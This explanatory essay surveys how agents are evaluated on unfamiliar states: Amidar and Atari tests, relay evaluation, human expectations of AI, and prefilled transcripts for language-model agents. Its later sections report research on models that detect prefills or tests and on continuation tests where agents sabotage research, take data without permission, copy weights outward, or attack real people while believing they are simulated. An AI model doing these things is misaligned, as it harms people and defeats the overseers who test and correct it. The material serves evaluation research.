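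The measure of overgeneralisation is the reward model's mean squared error where rewards are hidden, divided by its error where they are visible. The ratio was 1.004 without cacti and more than 2 billion with them. The second figure mostly reflects how well the model fitted the left half. Predicting 1 when the true reward is −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so a ratio of 2 billion requires an error close to zero where rewards are visible.

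To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting weights. These models should agree about familiar plants but may disagree about new ones. At each training step, the algorithm samples N models and improves the policy using the k that predict the lowest rewards for it. Suppose seven of ten models predict a reward of 1 for watering an unknown plant and three predict −1. The average is 0.4, which favours watering. The average of the lowest five is −0.2, and the lowest prediction is −1, so a cautious robot leaves the plant alone.

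In the final experiment, the robot could learn about both ordinary plants and cacti in the left half. The right half also contained five new kinds of plant. With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind 4.0 times per episode, about as often as the ordinary plants beside it, and hardly ever watered the other four. Policies based on the worst of ten models watered that kind about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 29% more. Using the worst five of ten worked almost as well.

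Part of the improvement may come simply from using many reward models, since a group of models is often more accurate than one. Caution helps only if doing nothing is safe. If the new plants had needed water, the cautious robot would have let them dry out. On the altered Amidar boards, the agent failed by standing still.

### What the added states can no longer test

An agent's success in a state it trained on doesn't show that it can generalise to that state, so an evaluator needs to know how the developer widened the training. Random starts, self-trajectory augmentation and Explore-Go add only states that the agent can reach by legal moves from its usual starts. With a zero threshold, the unreachable states therefore remain unreachable and can still serve as a test, but off-policy states become less informative. For instance, if an agent began its training episodes with 50 random actions,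 an evaluator can't assume that a few random actions will put it in an unfamiliar state.

In domain randomisation, the developer instead generates many versions of an environment, such as rooms with different colours or robots with different weights, and trains on all of them. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that this often adds states that were previously unreachable. An evaluator who picks a colour from the same range is testing a state that training could have included.

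An agent may also never meet some of the states it could reach in training, so a family of altered states may remain partly useful for testing. Suppose a developer trains an Amidar agent for 100,000 episodes, each on a board with one to four separate segments already filled, with each number equally likely. About 25,000 episodes begin with one filled segment. There are only 88 such boards, so the agent meets each about 284 times. Another 25,000 begin with four, but there are more than a million of those boards, so the agent meets fewer than 3% of them. A test with one filled segment would show only whether the agent had learned boards it had practised hundreds of times. Most boards with four would still be new to it, but success on them would show only that it can handle new examples of a change it has practised. The evaluator would need a different kind of change, such as an added piece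 of track, to find out whether the agent copes with changes it hasn't practised.

A developer can also fit an agent to a test without training on it, by trying many settings and keeping those that score best. Weltevrede and colleagues guarded against this in the four rooms by choosing their settings on one set of unreachable layouts and reporting results on another.

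## Judging an agent on an unfamiliar state

In an example from Witty and colleagues, a self-driving car swerves on a newly paved road. Most people would conclude that its controller had not really learned to drive, which seems fair because new asphalt doesn't make driving harder. On sheet ice, the same swerving might be the best that any driver could manage. Poor performance alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent is bad or the state is hard.

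An agent's return from a state is the best possible return minus the agent's shortfall, and a test measures only the agent's return. Suppose an agent gets 40 on the usual board and 10 on an altered one. If the best possible return fell from 45 to 15, the shortfall is 5 on both boards and the agent plays as well as before. If the best possible return is still 45, the shortfall has risen from 5 to 35. The observer needs independent evidence of the best possible return on the altered board to decide between these explanations.

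### Ways to gauge difficulty

Comparing an agent's return with the best achievable return from the same state would show how well it performed, but evaluators can seldom compute the best return. In a gridworld, dynamic programming can do so by working backwards from the goal to find the value of the best move from each cell. Foley and colleagues point out that this is usually impractical in complex environments designed for people.

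Evaluators can sometimes use a strong search program in place of optimal play, as the chess tests did with Stockfish, but scoring an agent by how often it matches the program's first choice penalises other good moves. The program must also be reliable in the unfamiliar state. Go programs with two different network designs both mishandled rings of stones, so neither would have been reliable for evaluating the other's play in those positions.

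Relay evaluation compares the tested agent with the stranger, the agent that produced the state. Lan and colleagues recorded how much reward the strangers collected when they continued from the states they had handed over. In Humanoid, SAC strangers earned an average of 2,829 over the next 500 steps from states where the tested SAC agents failed, and 2,743 from states where they succeeded. In all 12 combinations of robot and stranger in this comparison, the strangers did at least as well from the states where the tested agents failed. The tested agents therefore didn't fail because the strangers were already in trouble, though this doesn't show that another agent could have taken over safely.

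An evaluator can also write down beforehand what a competent agent must do, then accept or reject agents accordingly. Foley and colleagues call this acceptance testing, and their three Breakout requirements are an example. The evaluator doesn't need to know the optimum, but the requirements must be precise. Their agents took about 20 times as long to clear some last bricks as others, so a requirement to clear them "quickly" doesn't specify how long an agent can take before it fails.

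Blüml and colleagues count a variation of a game as a simplification if human scores hold steady or rise. This matches what most observers mean by "easier", but human scores are a poor guide to the best achievable return because beginners may score far below it in both versions.

### The benchmark agents in Amidar

Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent on each of their five kinds of altered board. The table gives these agents' average total reward as a percentage of what the baseline agent earned in the ordinary game. The last column is a thought experiment in which someone replays the baseline agent's usual moves on the altered board without looking at the screen.

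| Change before play | Benchmark agent | Usual moves replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Segment added | 94% | About the usual reward |
| Enemy shifted | 74% | Unknown, as the enemy may be in the way |
| Enemies removed | 14% | At least the usual reward |
| One to four segments filled | 77% | At most four rewards fewer |
| Player moved | 90% | Unknown, as the moves lead elsewhere |

The replay works in three of the rows because the game is deterministic and the enemies follow a timetable. The same moves therefore take the player to the same places at the same times, when no enemy is there to catch it.

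The figure of 14% shows that an agent may not earn more reward on a board that looks easier, even after training on it. Witty and colleagues don't explain the result. If removing enemies changes nothing else, the board can't be the cause, because the replayed moves would earn about seven times as much. An evaluator who mistook the trained agent's score for the best possible score would conclude that an agent earning 14% played perfectly.

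A benchmark is only a lower bound on the reward achievable on a board, so the evaluator should use the highest lower bound available. For the boards with filled segments, the replay may provide it. If the baseline usually earns more than about 17 rewards, losing four of them is a smaller shortfall than the benchmark agent's 23%.

A high benchmark is more informative, but only about the average board. If one starting position in ten were hopeless and the rest normal, the average for moved players would still be 90%.

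### "Closer to finished"

The Amidar agent's collapse on a board with one filled segment seems to count against it even without a benchmark. The board was slightly closer to completion, so Witty and colleagues expected an agent with a general policy to do well there. Some premises of this argument are less certain than others.

The comparison assumes that the goal is the same on both boards, which is true because the agent still earns a reward for each unfilled segment. But an agent closer to the end has less reward left to earn. This hardly matters with 87 of 88 segments remaining, but on a nearly finished board the observer should compare the share of the remaining reward that each agent collects.

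The argument also assumes that the change creates no new obstacle. In Amidar, a filled segment doesn't block the player or affect the timetable, and the replayed moves would lose just one reward. In other games, getting closer to the end can make progress harder. A Breakout player with one brick left has to aim, whereas almost any return hits a brick when the wall is full.

These two premises show that the agent could have done almost as well as usual. To conclude that a competent agent *would* have done so, the observer must also assume that it represents the board as a person does, as a set of separate segments, one of which is already filled. Nothing in the agent's training required this. In training, the filled segments always matched the route the player had taken, so a network could use the pattern of filled track to tell how far along its route it was. A segment filled in advance would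 then mislead it, though the experiment doesn't show that this happened.

Judging the agent by a human way of seeing the board is fair if the claim is that it has mastered the game, because a master of Amidar should be able to fill the other 87 segments whatever its internal representation. It would be unfair if the only claim were that the agent scores well from its usual start. The standard is not impossibly high. Witty and colleagues cite Schema Networks, a 2017 system by Kansky and colleagues that extrapolated well under similar conditions with a suitable representation. In 2018, however, nobody had shown this for deep agents that learn from pixels.

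Success on this board would have been weaker evidence than failure, because an agent that ignored the screen and repeated its usual moves would also have passed.

### What people infer from the successes they see

Observers often have to predict how a system will perform in cases they haven't tested, and researchers have studied how they make these predictions. Most of the experiments concern language models and other AI tools. The habits of judgement they reveal may also apply to game-playing agents, but those experiments don't test whether they do.

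Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people extrapolate. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. When expectations did change, the changes followed a pattern that a small language model, BERT, could partly predict. BERT predicted that people would change their beliefs 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

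These inferences matter because people use them to decide where to use a model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic and a broader one that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. If a user concludes that the broader model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong. The narrower model makes no mistakes if the user uses it only for arithmetic.

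To compare real models, they scored how well people's predicted beliefs matched each model's answers:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the believed chance of a correct answer, y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and α is the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. A person should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the worst at 99%, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. However, the reversal is slight, since all eight scores at 99% lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and they came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The low level of all eight scores is more striking. Wrong answers get almost all the weight at this threshold, so the scores imply that people would have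 given the models a roughly 60% chance of being correct on questions the models got wrong.

An observer may also assume that an agent's different abilities are highly correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect this of AI agents even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested a related assumption, that what is hard for people is hard for AI. Judging people by human difficulty is reasonable. If strong students fail an easy problem 1% of the time and weak students fail it 20% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that a student is weak by 20. On a hard problem with failure rates of 60% and 90%, a failure multiplies them by only 1.5. But on 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5's success was unrelated to how many people failed each one. Participants still expected it to do worse on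 the problems people find hard, and lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy one.

This led to poor decisions in another experiment, in which participants assigned 60 problems to a person or an AI and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. An observer who makes the "closer to finished" argument is projecting in a similar way if they call a board easy because a person would find it easy.

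Later work complicates this account. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error in ten to $0.21 after five. But bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if it is clear enough to learn. The pattern in this study was unusually clear because the tasks appeared roughly in order of difficulty.

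Expectations also persist when the task changes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Each additional 10 points in a person's final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one task was associated with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next. Within a task, people revised their estimates at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose an observer starts with 80% confidence that an agent will succeed, equivalent to having seen eight successes in ten trials. After five failures in a row, Bayes' rule lowers that confidence to 8/15, or 53%, but someone who updates at half that rate would still be 67% confident. An observer who has just watched an agent excel in ordinary play may therefore need to see many failures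 on altered boards to form an accurate view.

### The agent's own estimate as a warning

If an agent predicts its return, an observer might be able to use the prediction to anticipate a failure. The observer can't use value estimate error (VEE) for this, because calculating it also requires the obtained return, which the observer learns only after the agent has played.

Predictions can be wrong on average and still be useful. If an agent's predictions were always 50 too high, an observer could subtract 50. Predictions can warn of failure if they are lower in the states where the agent will fail. The Amidar agent's overestimates mean that an observer couldn't treat its predictions as accurate, but they don't show whether the predictions were at least lower on the worst boards.

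The SAC agents' predictions, which Lan and colleagues used to choose practice states, tended to be lower before failures. SAC has no separate estimate for a state, so these are its estimates for the action it would choose. In Humanoid, they averaged 305 (standard deviation 182) before successful takeovers from SAC strangers and 103 (standard deviation 136) before failed ones. If these figures describe single states and the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen success would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 81% of the time. The same calculation gives 71% in Walker2d and 63% in Hopper, compared with 50% by chance.

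Unlike the Amidar agent, the SAC agents seem to have underestimated their future rewards in many unfamiliar states. After successful takeovers from SAC strangers, they earned about 2,733 in 500 steps, or 5.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, a steady 5.5 per step gives a return of about 550, far more than the predicted 305. The comparison is rough because SAC's estimates include a bonus for varied actions. Still, the drop in predicted return, from about 590 in the agents' own states to 305, seems to be partly due to unfamiliarity, whether or not the new states were dangerous.

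This makes it hard to choose a cutoff below which the observer should intervene. In Humanoid, the estimates averaged 145 in TD3 strangers' states where the SAC agents failed, but only 140 in SA-PPO strangers' states where the SAC agents succeeded. A cutoff that works for one kind of stranger could give many false alarms with another.

Language-model agents usually have no numerical value estimate, but an observer can ask for one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for estimates on 100 software repair tasks. One agent changed the code, and another agent using the same model reviewed the change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

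| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Chance that a success gets the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated good changes from bad ones. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for successes and failures, so they became more realistic on average but no better at distinguishing failures from successes. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failures, but with so few tasks this could be chance.

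Falling confidence was no more reliable. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its agents' runs to 17% at three quarters, but it also fell in successful runs. These were ordinary benchmark tasks that weren't chosen to be unfamiliar, so the results don't show how such estimates would change when a model meets an unfamiliar state.

### Changing one feature at a time

An observer who knows that the agent is at fault still can't tell from a low score what the agent got wrong. If an Amidar agent fails after taking over from a person, the cause could be the player's position, the enemies, the filled segments or any combination of them, which makes seven possible explanations. More human games don't necessarily help, because the three features change together as people play.

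In a deterministic game, an agent with fixed choices repeats the same run exactly, so if an intervention changes just one feature of the game, that change must have caused any difference in reward. Witty and colleagues distinguish between adding or removing something, such as an enemy, and varying a quantity, such as how far an enemy has moved along its path. Varying a quantity can also show how large a change the agent tolerates. They recommend testing changes that the agent is likely to encounter in use.

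The Atari game Pong shows why playing differently may not be enough. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so their positions are closely related. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work in which Delfosse and colleagues found that trained agents relied on the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent didn't reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that played properly.

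Another player's games would not have exposed it either. The opponent follows the ball whoever controls the other paddle, so the relation between the opponent's position and the ball's holds in off-policy states too. HackAtari breaks this relation by keeping the opponent still whenever the ball approaches the agent. The ball moves as before and stays visible, but the agent's performance drops. This changes a rule and not just a state, but it is still a fair test of whether the agent tracks the ball, because the new rule doesn't affect how to return it.

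A change to one feature can also alter its relation to others. Moving the player in Amidar changes its distance from every enemy and separates it from the trail of filled segments that normally leads to it. To test whether the missing trail causes the failure, an experimenter could move the player to the same place and also fill a trail to it from the usual start. If the agent then played normally, the missing trail would be the likely cause. If the agent still did not move, the experimenter would have to consider other causes, such as the timing of the enemies.

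Testing one change at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two changes are combined. An agent might cope with a moved player or a shifted enemy alone, but not with both together. If three features can each be normal or altered, testing every combination takes only 2³ = 8 kinds of board, including the unaltered one. Ten features would take 1,024, so an evaluator would have to choose which combinations to test.

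## Language-model agents that continue work they did not begin

A language-model agent works by extending a transcript. The transcript contains the agent's instructions, its earlier turns and any responses from outside, such as a user's replies or the output of a program it ran. The model takes the transcript as input and writes the next turn. The full state also includes anything else that affects what happens next, such as the files on the computer.

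An evaluator can start the agent from a transcript of its own earlier work, a transcript of another model's or a person's work, or a transcript that somebody has edited or invented. These sources roughly correspond to on-policy, off-policy and unreachable states, though the "unreachable" category is hard to apply to text. Text placed in the model's turns that the model did not write there is called a prefill.

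### What a model could have written

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole turn is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens:

Pr(turn | transcript so far) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Normally none of these factors is exactly zero, so the model could in principle write anything in its own turns. Some sampling settings discard the least probable tokens, which makes any text that includes one of them strictly unreachable. Otherwise, whether a text counts as unreachable depends on the threshold α.

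A threshold on the probability of a turn's exact wording would exclude almost every turn. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, even if it is ordinary. It makes more sense to measure how often the model produces a certain kind of turn, such as one that recommends tea over coffee.

The parts of a transcript that the model did not write, such as tool outputs, can be unreachable in the strict sense. Suppose a transcript shows the agent successfully deleting a file, but the next directory listing still contains it. If nothing could have restored the file, nothing the model wrote could have led to that transcript.

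If a model receives only the text of earlier turns, its next-token probabilities depend on that text and not on who wrote it. A prefill that exactly matches what the model would have written therefore leads to the same distribution of continuations, and the model can recognise a prefill only if it differs from what the model would have written. Text from the same model can also be off-policy, if the model wrote it under different instructions.

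### Why evaluators borrow transcripts

Some situations occur too rarely for an evaluator to wait for them. If a model tried to copy itself to an outside server in one run out of 100,000, an evaluator would need about 50 million runs to observe 500 attempts. It takes much less work to write the start of 500 attempts and have the model continue them, but this doesn't measure how often the model would start one itself.

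Borrowed transcripts also let evaluators compare models from the same starting point. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used them in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* to test base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Base models often produce malformed output in ordinary agent software. Training each one to use the software would cost more and change the model under test.

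The researchers instead took the opening steps of a run by an instruction-tuned model and let the base models continue from there. For each task, every base model received the same opening. In these steps, the instruction-tuned model might explore the folders or inspect relevant files, but the researchers checked that the steps did not reveal the solution. The software also gave a model one hint if it submitted its work without changing anything, and one if it kept repeating an action.

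On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the six base models solved between 7.1% and 37.7% of tasks per attempt with one agent program and between 4.0% and 39.2% with another. The models ranked similarly with both programs (correlation 0.89). In eight attempts with the first program, Qwen3-30B solved 24.2% of the tasks at least once but none every time, while MiMo-V2.5 solved 82 tasks every time.

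These scores measure how well a model finishes a task after a competent start, not whether it could have made that start itself. Relay evaluation also hands one agent's work to another, but it does so to test the takeover, whereas the handoff here is a way to get the base model started.

Qin and colleagues also tested successive versions of a model from its initial training. The success rate rose from 10.2% to 27.3% during the stage that introduced text resembling agents' transcripts. That stage also quadrupled the length of text used in training, so either change could explain the improvement. The model may also have become more familiar with the borrowed openings, which would raise its score even if it had become no better at solving the problems.

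### Recorded screens and live use

An easy way to test agents that operate phones and websites is to show them screens from recorded runs and count how often they choose the recorded action. The evaluator moves on to the next recorded screen whatever the agent chose, so the agent never faces the consequences of its own mistakes, and every test state comes from another policy.

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed when this score predicts success in live use. Two difficulties are that a live agent may reach screens that the recordings do not contain, and that several actions may be valid when only one earns credit. For example, a user might open a settings page from a menu or through a search box.

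Let M be the average probability that the agent chooses the recorded action, and η the average probability that it chooses a different valid one, both measured on recorded states. The average probability of an invalid action there is 1 − M − η. Let H be the maximum number of steps in a task. The factor C measures how far the agent's states differ from the recorded ones: at any step of a live run, no state is more than C times as common as it is in the recordings overall. The probability J of completing a task live then satisfies

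J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

The derivation assumes that a task fails only if the agent takes at least one invalid action. The probability of an invalid action at any single step is at most C × (1 − M − η), so the probability of failure over H steps is at most H × C × (1 − M − η). The result also requires every state the agent reaches to occur in the recordings, so it does not apply to an agent that reaches an unrecorded screen.

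Suppose every task and recording has ten steps. Yang and colleagues treat the history as part of the state, so each state belongs to one particular step. The states from any one step make up a tenth of the recordings, so C is at least 10 even for an agent that behaves exactly like the demonstrator. With C at 10, an agent that chooses the recorded action 60% of the time and another valid action 39.9% of the time is guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time. If it chooses another valid action 39% of the time instead, the guaranteed success rate drops to zero, although its score against the recordings is still 60%.

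The guarantee is very conservative. If the second agent's states matched the recorded ones at every step, its 1% rate of invalid actions would cause at most 10% of tasks to fail. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what can make the recorded score misleading than for predicting live success.

Yang and colleagues also compared recorded and live scores across versions of their agents saved during training. On phone tasks, the correlation was 0.89 when training included a KL regularisation penalty and 0.63 when it did not. The penalty keeps the agent's action probabilities close to those of an earlier model that imitated recordings. This limits how far the agent moves towards new screens and towards valid actions that earn no credit. Each group had only about 14 saved versions, judging by the reported significance levels, so the difference in correlation could be chance.

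An agent's live success rate can fall much more than its score on recorded tasks. When the researchers trained and tested their smallest agent without written reasoning, its score on recorded phone tasks fell from 55.8% to 48.7%, while its live success rate fell from 25.2% to 12.2%. Errors that accumulate over a task could produce this gap. An agent that is 13% less likely to get each step right completes about half as many five-step tasks.

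The recordings can also contain errors. Yang and colleagues found mistakes in roughly 20% of the action types and coordinates in AndroidControl, the source of their recorded phone tests, and corrected them before testing.

### Three kinds of prefill

In safety tests, evaluators also need to know whether a model can tell that its earlier turns are not its own. A model that recognises a staged situation might behave better in the test than it would in a real one. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studies this ability.

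The researchers began with harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, because a model may refuse to continue a harmful text even if it does not recognise that someone else wrote it. GPT-5 generated the questions, and 1,527 remained after duplicates were removed. Each tested model answered seven rewordings of every question, and they kept only the questions where it made the same choice all seven times. For Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652 questions.

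Seven matching answers don't prove that the opposite answer is very improbable. If a model chose blockbusters 10% of the time, it would have a 48% chance of choosing indie games in all seven answers. Some of the opposing prefills may therefore express choices the model would occasionally make by itself.

The researchers inserted text in three ways:

- A **thinking** prefill is the beginning of the model's reasoning, cut off in the middle of a sentence.
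- A **direct-answer** prefill is roughly the first 25 words of its reply, also cut off.
- A **past-round** prefill is a complete earlier answer, after which the user asks for a final choice.

Each prefill argued for or against the model's usual choice. In the main experiment, the tested model had written the prefills itself when instructed to argue for a particular option. The prefills were off-policy because the model would not normally have argued that way when given only the question.

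### Detection and resistance

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else, and required an immediate answer. To measure resistance, they had another model judge whether the final choice differed from the one in the prefill. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.5 reacted to prefills that opposed its usual choice.

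| Prefill | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past round | 9% | 4% | 28% |

It never reported a prefill when there was none. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered text, was therefore between 55% and 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model often showed one reaction without the other. After a direct-answer prefill, it frequently continued the argument and then answered that the text was not all its own. After a past-round prefill, it more often changed its choice without attributing the earlier answer to anyone else. Across all eight models, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

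The detection question came last, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had recognised the prefill while it was writing. Resisting the prefill can itself create evidence of it, because a model that abandons the inserted choice leaves two conflicting answers in the transcript. When Claude Opus 4.5 detected a past-round prefill and explained why, it cited such a contradiction in half of its explanations.

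When the model could reason before answering, it detected up to 95% of the thinking prefills. It detected fewer prefills of every kind when the question did not mention that someone might have inserted text. The range of 9% to 35%, which comes from one deliberately cautious test, is therefore not the limit of what the model can detect.

### Style and content

To separate the effect of style from that of content, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the prefills without changing their arguments. This change multiplied Claude Opus 4.5's odds of detecting a prefill by 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 20%, for example, to 54%. Rephrasing had little effect on resistance.

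Prefills that argued against the model's usual choice showed the opposite pattern, multiplying the odds of resistance by 32 but the odds of detection by only 1.7. The large effect on resistance is unsurprising, because resisting a prefill that supports the usual choice means abandoning that choice. A model with stable preferences will tend to return to them whether or not it recognises the inserted text.

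Evaluators can make prefills harder to detect by imitating the model's normal style. When the researchers supplied five of Claude Opus 4.5's ordinary answers as examples for writing the prefills, the model detected only 6% of the thinking prefills and none of the other two kinds. The test used short answers to casual questions, and a long run with many tool calls may be harder to imitate.

The researchers also tested prefills that no model would plausibly write in reply to such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the originals as pirate speech, in capitals with many exclamation marks, or in an exaggeratedly cute internet style. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 93% of the pirate prefills, 88% of those in capitals and 92% of the cute ones. DeepSeek V3 detected none of the first two kinds and 7.5% of the third. A model's failure to report a prefill therefore doesn't show that the transcript was realistic.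 The strange styles may have drawn some models into role-play, so these results are not directly comparable with the main ones.

### Continuing misaligned work

Continuation tests put a model in the middle of harmful work and check whether it continues. Wang and colleagues used 500 transcripts in which an agent sabotages research, accesses data without permission or tries to copy a model's weights to an outside server. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their realism over several rounds of revision. The researchers cut each transcript just before a harmful message in its last quarter and let the tested model write one turn. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether that turn continued the harmful behaviour.

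GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the earlier actions in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Opus 4.5 openly acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong more often than any other model, in about 48% of cases. Most models did so in fewer than 10%.

When the researchers then asked who had written the earlier messages, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the prefilled runs. This suggests that many of its good results could come from recognising the prefill, but it doesn't measure how well the model recognises its own work. A control would require misaligned runs that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced itself, and these are hard to obtain. If f is the share of such runs that it would also disown, its balanced accuracy is

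(0.88 + 1 − f) / 2

This is 94% if the model would disown none of its own misaligned runs (f = 0), but only 50% if it would disown 88% of them. A model might disown such runs because harmful behaviour doesn't fit how it normally describes itself.

A model can also refuse to continue a prefill without recognising it as one. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used 331 questions about morality and about traits such as power-seeking and willingness to deceive. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the opposing thinking prefills, compared with 49% on the casual questions, yet its balanced detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected openly, it treated the inserted text as its own mistake or criticised the question.

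A newer model may score better on a continuation test because it is more inclined to stop harmful work, better at recognising it as harmful, or better at detecting prefills or tests. To pass consistently by detection alone, a misaligned model would have to object to harmful runs invented for the test but never expose a real harmful run of its own.

Developers report related tests in system cards, which they publish to describe a model's abilities and risks. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that the model would generally continue an attempt to copy itself elsewhere once it appeared to have started one. They also cite the 2026 cards for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview for examples of evaluations that use prefills.

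### Success and formatting as clues

Wang and colleagues got the missing controls from harmless work, where a model's own transcripts are easy to collect. They collected transcripts of software repairs, other agent tasks and ordinary chats from six models, then asked each model whether it had written a given transcript. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5.2 had a general ability to recognise its own work. With the basic wording of the question, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the software repairs and 52% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the repairs and 74% on the chats.

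Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more likely to say that a run was their own if it had succeeded. This can look like self-recognition when the models being compared differ in ability. Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of its own runs and the other models succeed in 40% of theirs. If it says that every successful run is its own and every failed run is not, its balanced accuracy is (70% + 60%) / 2 = 65%, although it has considered only whether each run succeeded.

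Claude Opus 4.6 had a different bias and disowned almost every software run, including most of its own successful ones. This shows why the 88% figure for misaligned runs needs a control, because a high rate of disowning other models' work means little if the model also disowns its own.

The evaluation software can also leave clues. Inspect, the program that ran these tests, stored an identifier with each GPT-5.2 message. When it reloaded the messages for certain models, it added the identifier to the message text, inside a tag that Inspect's transcript viewer did not show. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the messages.

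Removing the tags changed the rate at which it attributed chats by 24 percentage points. On the software tasks, the rate changed by 8.5 points in the opposite direction, but that was only four of 47 transcripts. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the exact text sent to the model, since the evaluator's screen may not show all of it.

The thinking prefills in the preference test had a similar defect. Outsiders cannot write in Claude Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put the text in its visible reply, after a marker that opens a reasoning section. The model cited an unusual structure, chiefly this marker, in 97% of the explanations it gave for detecting these prefills. Much of its success at detecting them may therefore come from how the researchers inserted the text rather than from its content.

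### Suspicion that stays silent

Models may have information about a prefill without mentioning it. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in 198 existing conversations and asked 14 models to rate how likely it was that a particular turn came from a different source. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases.

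None of the 14 models had written the original conversations, so even the unaltered versions were off-policy for them. The experiment measured whether a model could find a turn that didn't match its surroundings, not whether it recognised its own writing. Replacing the entire history with one author's work would remove that mismatch.

A transcript can also seem artificial without containing a prefill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this in a simulation of work at an AI company, where models had opportunities to sabotage safety research. UK AISI (2026) reports that the models were close to chance at distinguishing transcripts of ordinary simulated tasks from records of AISI staff really using a coding agent. This is encouraging evidence of realism, but the institute cautions that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly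 confident it won't be caught.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, the model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. Its reasoning had referred to being in a simulation. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model appears to suspect a test, partly because some models also state during real use that they are in a simulation.

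The same reasoning applies to continuation tests. If a model denies having written the earlier turns but still continues the sabotage, the evaluator has observed harmful behaviour that the model might repeat whenever it mistakes a real situation for a staged one. If it denies having written them and stops, the evaluator still doesn't know what it would do in a run it began itself.
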